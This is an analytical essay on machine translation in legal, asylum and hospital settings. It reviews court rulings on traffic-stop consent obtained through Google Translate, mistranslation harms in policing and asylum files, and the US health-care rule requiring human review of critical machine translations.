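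At about three in the morning on September 21, 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. These details come from *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, an order that Judge Carlos Murguia of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas issued in June 2018.

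Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso, was visiting an uncle in Kansas City and had borrowed his girlfriend's car. After issuing a warning and saying "Adios", Wolting asked more questions, and Cruz-Zamora mentioned $7,700 in cash that he meant to spend on a car. Wolting then typed a request to search and pointed two fingers at his own eyes, then at the car. According to Wolting, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

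Google Translate mistranslated the word "search". It rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which asks whether the officer can look for the car. The Spanish verb *buscar* means to search for something, not to search through it. Google Translate turned the Spanish question back into English as "Can I find the car". Two professional interpreters testified at the hearing. Both thought a Spanish speaker would have to guess what the officer wanted, and one counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand.

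Nobody knows whether he ever saw that sentence. The patrol car's camera recorded his voice but not the laptop's screen, and Wolting kept no record of what he typed. He testified that it was either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Someone produced the famous mistranslation later by entering the likely question. It probably matches what appeared on the screen, but a small change in the English can change the Spanish, and Google can change its software at any time.

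### Why the consent failed

The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". On the recording, just before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora said in Spanish that something was in front of the car "because I'm going to look for it", and then "¿Cómo?", which can mean "How?" or "What do you mean?" He may have been puzzling aloud over a sentence with *buscar* in it. Wolting asked if he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and this time the answer was "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." But nobody could show what Wolting had typed the second time, or therefore what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to.

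Prosecutors can sometimes fill such a gap with evidence of the driver's behavior. In an earlier Kansas case, the driver had also read a search request written in Spanish. In another, a Mandarin speaker said in a recorded phone call from jail that she had given the officer permission to look in the trunk. Cruz-Zamora only stood by the road during the search, where Wolting had told him to. Murguia declined to treat that as consent, because a person who thinks he has been given an order would do the same.

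The government's second argument was that the mistake was Google's. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, so they make an exception when an officer relied reasonably and in good faith on someone else's mistake. The prosecutors added that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not check a human interpreter's work either.

Murguia replied that relying on Google Translate to obtain consent was itself unreasonable, especially when an officer had better options. Wolting agreed that a live interpreter would be more reliable, although he also testified that he had not known one was available. The order does not really answer the point about human interpreters, but one answer is that an interpreter who sees a puzzled face can rephrase the question and later testify about what she said.

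The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy took a harder line. *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches* doubted that the good-faith exception should ever cover reliance on Google Translate. The Supreme Court had applied the exception to an officer who trusted a faulty police database of arrest warrants, but police build such databases for that purpose and they are usually accurate. Everyone knows, the post argued, that Google Translate gives only a rough idea of the meaning. That was a fair description at the time, but the argument depends on how well the technology works. If a newer system hardly ever mistranslated an officer's request to search, the officer's trust in it would be easier to defend.

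Murguia did accept that an officer might reasonably use the tool to ask for a name or a destination. He relied on the interpreters, who had said that it translated word for word and could not take context into account. Errors in such basic questions are also easier to notice than errors in a request for consent. A garbled "Where are you going?" usually produces an answer that doesn't fit, and the officer tries again, as Wolting did several times. A request for consent needs only a "yes", and the officer can't tell from that answer whether the tool translated the question correctly.

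### Nearly the same words in Texas

A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had accepted almost the same Spanish. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes the case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*, for Texas lawyers. A trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", pointing to his eyes and then to the trunk. Salas Antuna opened the trunk, which contained nothing of interest. The trooper then looked up a question on Google Translate and asked twice, with gestures, "¿Puedo buscar?" Salas Antuna said yes both times, and the second search uncovered methamphetamine.

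The court conceded that the phrase was not a "legally precise translation" of "May I search". It applied the regional federal appeals court's test, under which any wording is sufficient if a reasonable person would understand it, in context, as a request to examine the car. It also held that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith.

Murguia thought the two cases differed because Salas Antuna had opened his trunk after a question in English, which suggested that he knew what the trooper wanted. The Spanish also differed slightly. "¿Puedo buscar?" leaves open what the officer is looking for, and he can point at the car to show that he wants to search it. Adding "el auto" matches the English more closely word for word but is more misleading, because it makes the car the thing he is looking for.

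### An accurate translation of the wrong word

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, the English was ambiguous before it was translated. Dubow (2021) wrote the opinion for nine judges of the Pennsylvania Superior Court. In December 2018 a state trooper, Jeremy Hoy, stopped Carmenates, who immediately said that he spoke only Spanish. Hoy told him that they "could make it work", and the two men passed a phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate.

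The app began translating whenever a speaker paused, and it left many of Carmenates' longer answers untranslated. The translation of one answer included the words "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". There was a large toy bear in the car, so the answer probably made sense in Spanish. Hoy testified that he had no trouble understanding the replies.

Hoy then asked through the app to "see" the luggage. Carmenates said yes, opened the rear door and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. It contained marijuana, and the bags held about 39 pounds in all. Carmenates testified that he had taken "see" literally and did not think he could refuse once the trooper began to point.

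A flawless translation of "see" would have caused the same misunderstanding. The court criticized Hoy for choosing that word over "search", "examine" or "look inside". It also gave weight to his failure to use a printed Spanish consent form that he had in his patrol car. There were problems besides the language barrier, since Hoy still had the driver's documents, had kept him standing in the cold without a jacket, and had not told him he could say no. The judges upheld the suppression of the evidence.

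A smaller panel of the same court had decided the opposite in September 2020, and the court withdrew that decision before rehearing the case. The recording was the same both times, so the question was evidently close.

### Consent fails, but the evidence stays in

In *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania accepted the driver's argument about translation but denied her motion. In February 2020, a state police corporal, Mark Conrad, had questioned her by speaking into Google Translate on his phone. The app translated her description of her boyfriend, a truck driver, as "My boyfriend is a trailer" and her plan to call him as a plan to "mark" him.

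Conrad then said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The Spanish version used the verb *registrar*, and an FBI linguist translated the sentence back as "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." Ramirez-Mendoza nodded and said "uh-huh". Conrad found a large package of fentanyl.

*Registrar* can mean to search as well as to register, so the app's verb was arguably better than *buscar*. But the government never called the linguist as a witness and offered no other evidence of what the word meant, so the judge refused to assume that it meant "search". Even if it did, he added, the app had turned a question into a statement, and a police officer's announcement that he likes to search cars is harder to refuse than a request. It did not matter that the app usually worked, since "It need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent."

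The judge admitted the evidence under a different exception, which lets police search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause to think it contains contraband. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown a driver's license that appeared to belong to someone else, and she was driving rapidly from California to New York. The car officially belonged to another person, smelled strongly of air freshener, and had a single key in the ignition and two phones inside.

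Conrad had learned about that journey through Google Translate. In Kansas, Murguia had thought the tool acceptable for simple facts such as a destination, but here such a fact became one of the grounds for a search. If an app mistranslates a city or a date, the driver may seem to be lying, and evasive answers can support probable cause. An officer who notices a contradiction should ask again in different words before treating it as suspicious.

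### Rulings from 2024 and 2025

The verb *registrar* came up again in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Enrique Martinez* (2024). An officer in Alabama had used Google Translate to ask about the journey, but he used his own Spanish to ask for consent to search: "¿Me permite registrar vehiculo?" He had taken a three-day class called "Survival Spanish for Police Officers".

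The defense pointed out that Google Translate translates his question as "allow vehicle registration?" A court interpreter testified that *revisar* was the more common word, and that a colleague in Cuba, where Martinez came from, said nobody there would understand *registrar* as "search". But a border officer who had asked for consent more than a thousand times could not recall anyone misunderstanding the word, and the US drug enforcement agency uses it on its Spanish consent form. The interpreter conceded that he himself had not been confused in context.

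The trial judge found that Martinez had understood, and the appeals court agreed. Martinez later testified at his trial and never mentioned being confused. The Alabama court accepted the same verb that the Pennsylvania court rejected, mainly because it heard witnesses explain it. A back-translation would have been of little use in Alabama, because "vehicle registration" would have suggested a serious error in a phrase that people there apparently understood.

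In the most recent of these rulings, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld consent to a search that a Kentucky trooper had obtained through Google Translate. The trooper typed his questions, showed Ceja-Torres the Spanish translations and received sensible answers in English. When he asked to search the car, Ceja-Torres nodded. The defense submitted screenshots in which Google Translate had turned "search" into the Spanish for "register", but the judges called this concern hypothetical because there was no evidence of that error during the stop. They thought Ceja-Torres would have looked confused if he had been asked whether the trooper could register his vehicle.

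That may be too optimistic. The museum visitors who read misleading translations were about as confident as the others, and a nervous driver may nod at a puzzling sentence just to end the stop. The trooper testified that it was obvious when Spanish speakers misunderstood a translation, but he could only have known about the obvious misunderstandings.

| Case | How the officer asked | What the driver did | Valid consent? | Evidence allowed? |
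|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salas Antuna* (2017) | "¿Puedo buscar?", with gestures | Said yes, having already opened the trunk once | Yes | Yes |
| *Cruz-Zamora* (2018) | Probably "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" | Said "yeah" just after saying he did not understand | No | No |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021) | A statement with *registrar* | Nodded | No | Yes, because of probable cause |
| *Carmenates* (2021) | A request to "see" the luggage | Said yes and took out a suitcase | No | No |
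| *Martinez* (2024) | "¿Me permite registrar vehiculo?", in the officer's own Spanish | Nodded and said "no problemo" | Yes | Yes |
| *Ceja-Torres* (2025) | A typed question | Nodded | Yes | Yes |

The quality of the translation does not predict the result. A request using *buscar* held up in court once and failed once, and the same was true of *registrar*. The courts paid more attention to signs that the driver had understood, and to which side had to prove it.

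### Who has to prove what

The government carries the burden of proving consent, so in principle it should lose whenever nobody knows what the driver read, as it did in *Cruz-Zamora*. In *Ceja-Torres*, the lack of any evidence of a mistranslation counted against the driver. This was partly because the trial judge had already believed the trooper, and an appeals court overturns such findings only if they are clearly wrong. The driver also had no evidence of confusion, whereas Cruz-Zamora had nine recorded examples. Still, a driver can hardly prove a mistranslation without a record of the translation.

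The burden of proof also differs from a safety standard, because it determines who wins a dispute about one past event, not how reliable a translation tool ought to be. In *Ramirez-Mendoza*, the government had to show that consent was more likely than not. A judge who thought it 60% likely that a driver had understood a request and freely agreed would have to accept the consent, while a hospital would never approve a system that garbled four instructions in ten.

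Better records would settle many of these disputes. A patrol car's recording captures a spoken translation, so the court in *Ramirez-Mendoza* could tell which verb the app had used. Translated text on a laptop is lost unless the officer saves it. An app that stored the question, the translation, the time and the software version would let an interpreter check the wording later. In *United States v. Mendez-Bernal*, a Georgia case that the Pennsylvania court summarizes, the judge accepted consent obtained through an app partly because there was a certified translation of the conversation.

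A record only shows what the driver read. To prevent a misunderstanding, the officer can hand over a consent form that a professional has translated in advance. The judge in *Ramirez-Mendoza* called an accurate form the "gold standard" when no interpreter is available. It costs almost nothing per stop, and the driver's signature shows which words he or she agreed to. However, a form does not help a driver who cannot read, and human translators make mistakes in these forms too. One federal court rejected a form because its many language mistakes made it nonsensical, but the Sixth Circuit once upheld a search of a home even though the form mistranslated "search".

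The state has a stronger incentive than a clinic to prevent such errors, because it can lose its evidence if consent is invalid. But this incentive exists only when a search finds something, and in all six cases the police found drugs. A driver who misread the question and allowed a search that found nothing would have no evidence to suppress and little reason to go to court. Nobody knows how many such drivers there are, so we can't estimate from the rulings how often machine translation leads to an invalid search.

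None of the six cases involved a current large language model. The Kansas interpreters' objection that the tool ignored context applies less to a system that can be told a police officer is speaking to a driver. Such a system may well choose a better verb, but it could also make a mistranslation sound natural, giving the driver less reason to ask what the officer meant.

### A morning greeting read as a threat

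On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with a short greeting in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that police arrested him on suspicion of incitement without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post. They discovered the mistake while questioning him.

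The police confirmed the arrest, the suspicion behind it and the release. The account of the translation comes from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), a news agency report in Arab News, states that the police would neither confirm nor deny that account and that the man was released after a few hours.

It is less clear how the software made the mistake. Magid writes that the Arabic for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by one letter, while the agency report found no apparent similarity. Readers who discussed the case under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) identified the text as a single word of dialect, roughly "may He give them a good morning". They suggested that the software might have confused it with a similar word for "slaughter them" or "hurt", or picked a rare dictionary meaning,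 "to attack in the morning". IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017) adds that Facebook had announced its move to neural translation that August. Neural systems do badly with rare words, but nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was correct.

One reader tried the word in Google Translate and got "Become them", which is just as wrong but would not lead police to arrest anyone. Facebook's translation was dangerous because it made sense. The photograph also seemed to confirm it, since attackers had used bulldozers before. By contrast, context often exposes translation errors in hospitals, as when a patient reads that the treatment is insecticide.

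Officials who read many translated posts will see mostly false alarms, as with software that looks for rare translation errors. If one post in 100,000 contains a real threat, and software turns one harmless post in 10,000 into an apparent threat, about ten out of eleven alarming translations are wrong. The police need somebody to read the original post before they act on any of them, and reading a one-word greeting takes a few seconds.

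In the traffic stops, the driver at least saw the translation and could say he did not understand. The construction worker had no part in translating his post and could correct it only after the police had detained him.

### Asylum papers

Asylum seekers have to describe what happened to them, often several times, and officials compare the accounts. In Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), the translator Uma Mirkhail describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had denied. The woman had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail reviewed the papers in 2020 and found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

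A reviewer who scored that statement by itself might well have called the pronoun a minor error because the story still made sense, but the harm came from a different document. Neither MQM nor a medical harm scale would easily reveal this risk, since both grade an error by its effect on the text or its reader. For asylum papers, a reviewer also has to compare names, dates, places and the people present with everything else in the file.

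*The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, a page by Respond Crisis Translation, a group of volunteer and professional translators, describes what appears to be the same case, along with another. A survivor of domestic violence had described abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase literally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers use it for their father. It was translated literally, and the authorities at first denied her asylum. The error could change the kind of claim she had, because abuse by a parent and abuse by an employer can raise different legal questions. The group reports that its translators' help was decisive in winning both cases.

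Translation software has also turned names into months of the year and given wrong time frames, according to The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023). A reporter told PBS that translation tools had trouble translating military ranks in Pashto and Dari. Such errors can matter a great deal to Afghans whose asylum claim depends on having worked with American forces.

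These accounts are credible but hard to check. Most of them come from a single organization, Respond Crisis Translation, even when different outlets reported them. Its translators know the files firsthand, but they also have an interest in showing that human translation is needed. The court papers in the pronoun case are not public, so outsiders can't see whether the judge had other reasons for refusing the claim. One of the group's Afghan translators told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong if officials relied on machine translation. This is a guess based on his experience with the languages, and no study supports the number.

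No one knows how common the practice is either, which a policy analyst quoted in Taipei Times (2023) blamed on a broad lack of transparency in the US immigration system. The same article cites a 2019 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that officials had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting refugee applicants' social media posts. As with the construction worker, a mistranslated post could count against the person who wrote it, and a refusal may be much harder to undo than a few hours in custody. Several large translation companies with US immigration contracts also advertise machine translation, but each agency decides whether to use it.

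A researcher quoted by Context pointed out that applicants who speak only one of the two languages are very likely to miss such errors. The Pashto speaker could not read the English statement that contradicted her. She could have caught the error if, before she signed, someone had read the statement back to her in Pashto without using the same software.

### What courts and agencies require

None of the consent rulings bans translation apps. An officer can learn from them which facts a judge may consider afterwards, such as confusion during the conversation or a form left in the car, but not which software to use or how accurate it must be. *Ceja-Torres* and *Martinez* are unpublished opinions, which carry less weight as precedents.

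In immigration cases, older US regulations require a foreign-language document to come with a full English translation and a translator's signed statement that the translation is accurate and that he or she is competent to translate. Software cannot sign this statement, but a person can use software for the draft and then sign. The signature protects the applicant only if the signer compared the translation with the original.

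Rest of World reports that in March 2023 OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum. The rule binds OpenAI's customers, but it does little to help refugees who paste a letter into a free app because they have no one else to translate it.

*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's note on a decision of the UK tribunal that hears asylum appeals, discusses a witness letter translated by ChatGPT, the weight such evidence deserves and the need to check documents before filing them. How much weight a document deserves is a separate question from whether a court may consider it at all. The Pennsylvania judges drew the same distinction in *Carmenates*, where the driver had dropped one objection to admitting Google's translations but could still argue that they were unreliable. Giving a machine translation less weight is a sensible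 precaution against false evidence, but it can hurt an applicant whose letter is genuine and who could not afford a translator. If the original letter is in the file, the tribunal can have the disputed sentences translated again, which is fairer than discounting the whole letter.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that approximate translation is never good enough where people's rights are at stake, because people cannot present a claim or challenge evidence without language. That is a strong reason to provide interpreters, but courts may not have enough of them. Austin (2026) reports in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* that Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and has about five million inhabitants, had fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters working in October 2026. The shortage leaves defendants waiting, and low pay and stress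 make it hard to recruit more interpreters.

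## The US health-care rule on machine translation, and the harm of no translation

US courts judge translation apps case by case, but US hospitals have a written rule that a qualified translator must review machine translations of important texts. If no translator is available, the patient may go home with instructions in English. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that about 28.5 million people in the US had limited English in 2024. Whether the rule protects them depends partly on how much harm the English instructions cause.

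### What the regulation requires

The rule comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law of 2010. Section 1557 bans discrimination on several grounds, including national origin, which can cover a person's language. The regulation appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal rules. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if any one of these conditions applies:

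- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The conditions for requiring review depend only on the text. A Spanish translation by the best model of 2026 therefore needs the same review as a Somali translation of the same text by a much older system. A system's measured error rate, however low, does not exempt a hospital from the requirement.

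eCFR's *Definitions* sets out who counts as a qualified translator. The person must have demonstrated proficiency in written English and another written language, must be able to translate accurately and impartially without omissions or additions, and must follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. The definition doesn't mention a degree or a certificate. But a nurse who grew up speaking Vietnamese does not qualify just by saying so, and a hospital's approved bilingual staff do not qualify automatically either, because their approval covers speaking to patients and not writing.

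The rule applies to health programs that receive federal money, to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) itself, and to the insurance marketplaces created by the 2010 law. In *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from an advocacy group, Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) conclude that this includes virtually everyone operating in health care, from hospitals and insurers to nursing homes. The rule does not apply to patients, so no one breaks it when a patient photographs her English discharge sheet and translates it with her phone, even though she gets an unreviewed machine translation of a critical text.

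The rule is also stricter about bad translations than about missing ones. A hospital that hands out an unreviewed Spanish translation of a medication list has plainly violated it, but one that hands out the list in English has done so only if the "reasonable steps" required by the regulation included a translation, which is much harder to establish. A cautious hospital lawyer could therefore prefer the English list, even if the Spanish one would be safer for the patient.

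But the regulation also requires language help to be free, accurate and timely, so even a perfect translation falls short if it arrives after the patient has taken the wrong tablets for three days. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, discharge papers and consent forms must come with a notice, in English and at least the 15 languages most common among the state's residents with limited English, that free language help is available. A patient given English papers should at least learn from the notice that she can ask for help, though speakers of less common languages may not.

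HHS has long wanted a person to check machine translations. Slator reported that an earlier version of the department's rules accepted automated translation only if a qualified translator had reviewed the result and "edited it as needed". When HHS proposed the present rule in 2022, it cited studies whose error rates it considered too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies came before the large language models that now match professional translators in Spanish. They are therefore a weaker reason to review Spanish translations today than to review Somali or Armenian ones, because the models of 2024 still did badly in those two languages.

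### Three texts

It helps to apply the conditions to texts that a clinic sends every day.

| | Critical to rights, benefits or access? | Accuracy essential? | Complex, non-literal or technical? | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Arguably | For the date, time and place | No | Unclear |
| Medication change | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Consent form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

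The reminder is the hardest case to classify, although it looks simple. "Your appointment is on March 12 at 9:30" contains no technical language, but a patient who arrives on the wrong day gets no care that day, so one could call the reminder critical to access. A wrong date also makes it useless. If the reminder adds "Do not eat after midnight", accuracy clearly becomes essential, because the clinic may have to cancel a procedure if the patient has eaten breakfast.

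A clinic can avoid the question by having a translator approve the sentence once in each language and letting ordinary software fill in the date. It then uses no machine translation at all. This works for the many messages that differ only in a name or a number, although somebody still has to check that dates appear in a form the reader will understand. (In much of the world, 3/12 is the third of December.)

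The HHS Office for Civil Rights letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) advises clinics that use unreviewed machine translation for low-risk messages to warn patients that the text may contain errors. The letter explains the rule to health-care organizations but isn't binding. The warning is easy to add, but it would help more with a telephone number, because on its own it gives patients nothing to check the text against.

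A medication change needs review even when it is one line long. In "Hold the kidney medicine," "hold" means to temporarily stop taking the drug, but Google Translate turned the sentence into an instruction to keep taking it. Review is hard to arrange in time when a doctor changes a dose at eleven at night, the patient wants to go home, and the translator comes in at eight the next morning.

The regulation does not state that the review must come before the patient receives the text, but the letter from the Office for Civil Rights treats a later check as an exception for emergencies. In its example, an ambulance worker who has no other way to communicate with a patient uses machine translation until an interpreter is available, and a qualified translator must then check the output as soon as practicable. A hospital that lacks a translator every night would have trouble calling that an emergency.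 If it sent the sheet home and checked it in the morning, the check would protect the patient only if somebody then phoned to correct any mistakes.

A consent form meets all three conditions. Most of its wording is the same for every patient, so a hospital can have it translated in advance, as police can with a form for consent to a search. The paragraph the surgeon adds about the particular operation is the difficult part. Having a translator review it after the operation is nearly pointless, because finding a mistake then can't undo an operation the patient did not understand. An interpreter is the better safeguard, since the patient can ask questions. The Office for Civil Rights expects the interpreter to make sure the patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or refusing treatment.

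### The rule under the current administration

The rule took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until July 2025 to comply with all its language provisions. It has survived a change of administration, a court case and the federal government's broader retreat from translation.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same regulations. HHS listed those parts in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. They all concern gender identity, and the section on translation is not among them. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin.

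Meanwhile, the government has been cutting its own translations. An executive order of March 2025 made English the official language of the United States, and that July the Department of Justice announced a campaign across federal agencies to "minimize non-essential multilingual services". The department encouraged agencies to run some services only in English and to use AI where they still needed translations, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that the department also withdrew its older guidance on language access.

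None of this changes what a hospital has to do. Youdelman and de Kervor point out that the executive order applies only to federal agencies and doesn't require them to stop translating. HHS is in an awkward position because the Justice Department has encouraged it to use AI, but it must also follow its own regulation. It can do both by using the software and paying someone to review the important texts, but then it saves less money than the Justice Department hoped.

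A more important change came in July 2026, when HHS narrowed its enforcement of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also bans discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. HHS had long applied Title VI to practices that harm one group more than others, even if nobody intended this, but it now enforces the law only against intentional discrimination. Intent would be difficult to prove against a hospital that gives every patient the same English sheet, because the hospital formally treats them all alike.

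LeadingAge, an association of non-profit services for older people, explains that the change applies only to Title VI. The translation rule under Section 1557 remains in force, and it applies regardless of the hospital's intent. That makes the rule more important than before, but perhaps also easier to challenge. Section 1557's ban on national-origin discrimination is based on Title VI, so a hospital could argue that it too should cover only intentional acts. Courts have not yet settled this.

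The rule's weak point is enforcement. Patients can complain to the Office for Civil Rights, which judges each case by how important the communication was and how well the hospital's written procedures work. Youdelman and de Kervor add that patients can sue in certain circumstances. The office does pursue communication failures. In September 2026 HHS announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital that had not provided a sign-language interpreter for a deaf patient in the emergency department, and in April it had resolved two other complaints about deaf patients. There seems to be no comparable public case about an unreviewed machine translation. Patients know when they have no interpreter, but those who can't tell that a fluent translation is wrong have no reason to complain.

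Hospitals evidently use unreviewed translations. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) covers gaps in language help across the country. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the practical problems it identified in health care include reliance on relatives and children, and overreliance on machine translation without clear quality controls. Slator's *New US Federal Law Mandates HHS Guidance on Telehealth Language Access* describes a law that requires HHS to issue guidance on language help in remote consultations.

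### The argument against strict review

Critics of strict review claim only that machine translation is safer than what patients get now. Their argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

Professional translation is too slow at many hospitals, where it can take several days, but most of that time is waiting. Professionals took about seven minutes on average to correct a machine translation of a short discharge sheet, so a hospital with a translator on call could review many sheets before the patients left. The delay is largely a staffing decision for Spanish in a large city, but a small town may have no Tigrinya translator to hire.

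**Patients therefore rarely get translations.** A single study found that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language, and critics cite this figure more than any other. Wu and colleagues quote it in their test of three translation tools, as does Elaine Khoong, the physician who led the 2019 test of Google Translate, in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*. Khoong adds that fewer than 30% of outpatient settings offer professional translations of care plans.

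The 8% figure describes the patients in one study and can't be applied to 28.5 million people. It is also based on patients' preferred language. Some people who prefer Spanish read English well, and others may have had an interpreter explain the instructions before they left, so the study does not show that 92% went home without understanding what to do.

Khoong concludes that researchers should compare machine translation with English instructions as well as with professional translations. This is the right comparison for patients who would otherwise get only the English. But few people who can't read a medical instruction at home will give up. They will ask a relative or neighbor, or use an app. English only is therefore not always the real alternative, but this does little to support strict review, because these patients still end up with an unreviewed translation, and the hospital loses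 the chance to choose a good system, specify that the text is medical and warn the patient.

**English-only instructions can cause harm.** Direct evidence about written instructions is scarce, but UK health-safety investigators examined the case of a child who waited longer for a scan after the letters about it came only in English. A study that counted translation errors would have missed this case because nothing had been translated. Hospitals also tend to regard such letters as routine. A machine translation could well have prevented the delay if it had given the date and the preparation instructions correctly.

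Most other evidence concerns interpreters. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 American malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 in which language barriers played a significant part, and which together cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them the providers had not used competent interpreters, and in 12 they had relied on relatives or friends, including two minors. The cases are therefore evidence about using bystanders as interpreters as much as about having no help at all. Like recalls, they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs.

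They also cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters was followed by fewer readmissions, with an estimated saving of $161,404 a month after paying for the interpreting. There is no reason to expect the same benefit from software, because a patient can ask an interpreter what "hold" means but can't ask a machine-translated sheet.

### How the comparison depends on translators

The whole dispute can be written as a comparison of two policies. Let q be the share of patients for whom a reviewed translation is ready in time. Under strict review, everyone else gets English. If h is the chance of harm under each kind of text, strict review does more harm than unreviewed machine translation when:

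q × h(reviewed) + (1 − q) × h(English) > h(machine)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misunderstanding harms 5 in 1,000 patients who get a reviewed translation, 12 in 1,000 who get an unreviewed machine translation and 30 in 1,000 who get the text only in English.

| Reviewed translation ready in time | Harmed under strict review, per 1,000 | Harmed if everyone gets unreviewed machine translation, per 1,000 |
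|---|---|---|
| 8% | 28 | 12 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 12 |
| 72% | 12 | 12 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 12 |

Strict review does more than twice as much harm as the alternative at 8%, but it is the safer policy above 72%. Two people who agree about the software's quality can therefore disagree about the rule, because one is thinking of current hospitals and the other of hospitals that employ enough translators.

The figures in the table would be different for a language that the software translates poorly. If unreviewed translations harmed 40 patients in 1,000, even giving every patient the text in English would be safer, and a shortage of translators, however severe, would not justify using the software by itself.

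A third policy is to review whatever can be reviewed in time and give the remaining patients a machine translation with a warning. With the first set of numbers and 8% reviewed, this policy harms about 11 in 1,000 patients, fewer than either of the other two. In theory, it is always better than strict review if machine translation is safer than untranslated English. The regulation forbids this policy for medication changes and consent forms.

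### Khoong's narrower proposal, and the replies

Khoong and her colleagues suggest considering machine translation for low-risk communication from English into Spanish, where their tests found few errors and very little potential for harm. She wants both doctors and patients to know that the translation may be wrong, and she still recommends professional translators where possible. She expects that hospitals will soon do more harm by refusing machine translation in low-risk situations than by using it.

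The regulation already permits part of the proposal, since simple messages that aren't critical need no review. The disagreement is about which texts count as low-risk. The 8% figure is alarming because discharge instructions tell people which drugs to take and when to come back, and the rule protects this information most strictly. If "low-risk" excludes it, the proposal does little for the patients whose need is most urgent. Including it would require changing the regulation or having hospitals interpret it more loosely. Khoong has seen some flexibility in how people interpret the regulation, but accepts that it currently rules out machine translation alone for critical communication.

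The most serious difficulty with the proposal is languages other than Spanish. In Seattle, the software did about as well as the professionals in Spanish but was hardly usable in Somali. Khoong's restriction to Spanish takes this into account, but Spanish is also the language for which an American hospital can most easily find a translator. Scarcity of translators is a better reason to use software for Somali, but the software is least suitable for that language. A hospital that adopted the proposal would help its largest group of patients but not the smaller groups.

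False confidence could offset part of the benefit even in Spanish. A patient knows when she does not understand an English sheet, but she has little reason to ask about a fluent Spanish one with the hospital's name at the top, even if it contains errors. Staff may also skip the interpreter because the patient already has instructions in Spanish. The calculation above includes this effect only if h(machine) counts what patients and staff do with the translation, and studies that only rate errors in the text leave it out.

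Unreviewed translation could also weaken the incentive to employ translators. Hospitals mostly pay for language help themselves. Youdelman and de Kervor report that Medicare, the public insurance for older people, and most private insurers do not reimburse it, while 18 states pay for some of it through their programs for people with low incomes. A free alternative would therefore be tempting. With the invented numbers above, if a hospital under strict review has 80% of its translations reviewed in time, 10 patients in 1,000 come to harm. If the hospital may then use unreviewed translations as a fallback and lets its reviewed share fall to 8%, the figure rises to about 11, even though each patient without a reviewed translation is better off than with English.

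That reply depends on the rule making hospitals hire translators, and there is little sign so far that it does. An unenforced rule can discourage careful hospitals from using the software without persuading careless ones to pay for review. Researchers could test the rule's effect by comparing the share of patients who leave with instructions they can read before and after a hospital changes its policy. Khoong says no studies have yet shown that machine translation affects the quality of care.

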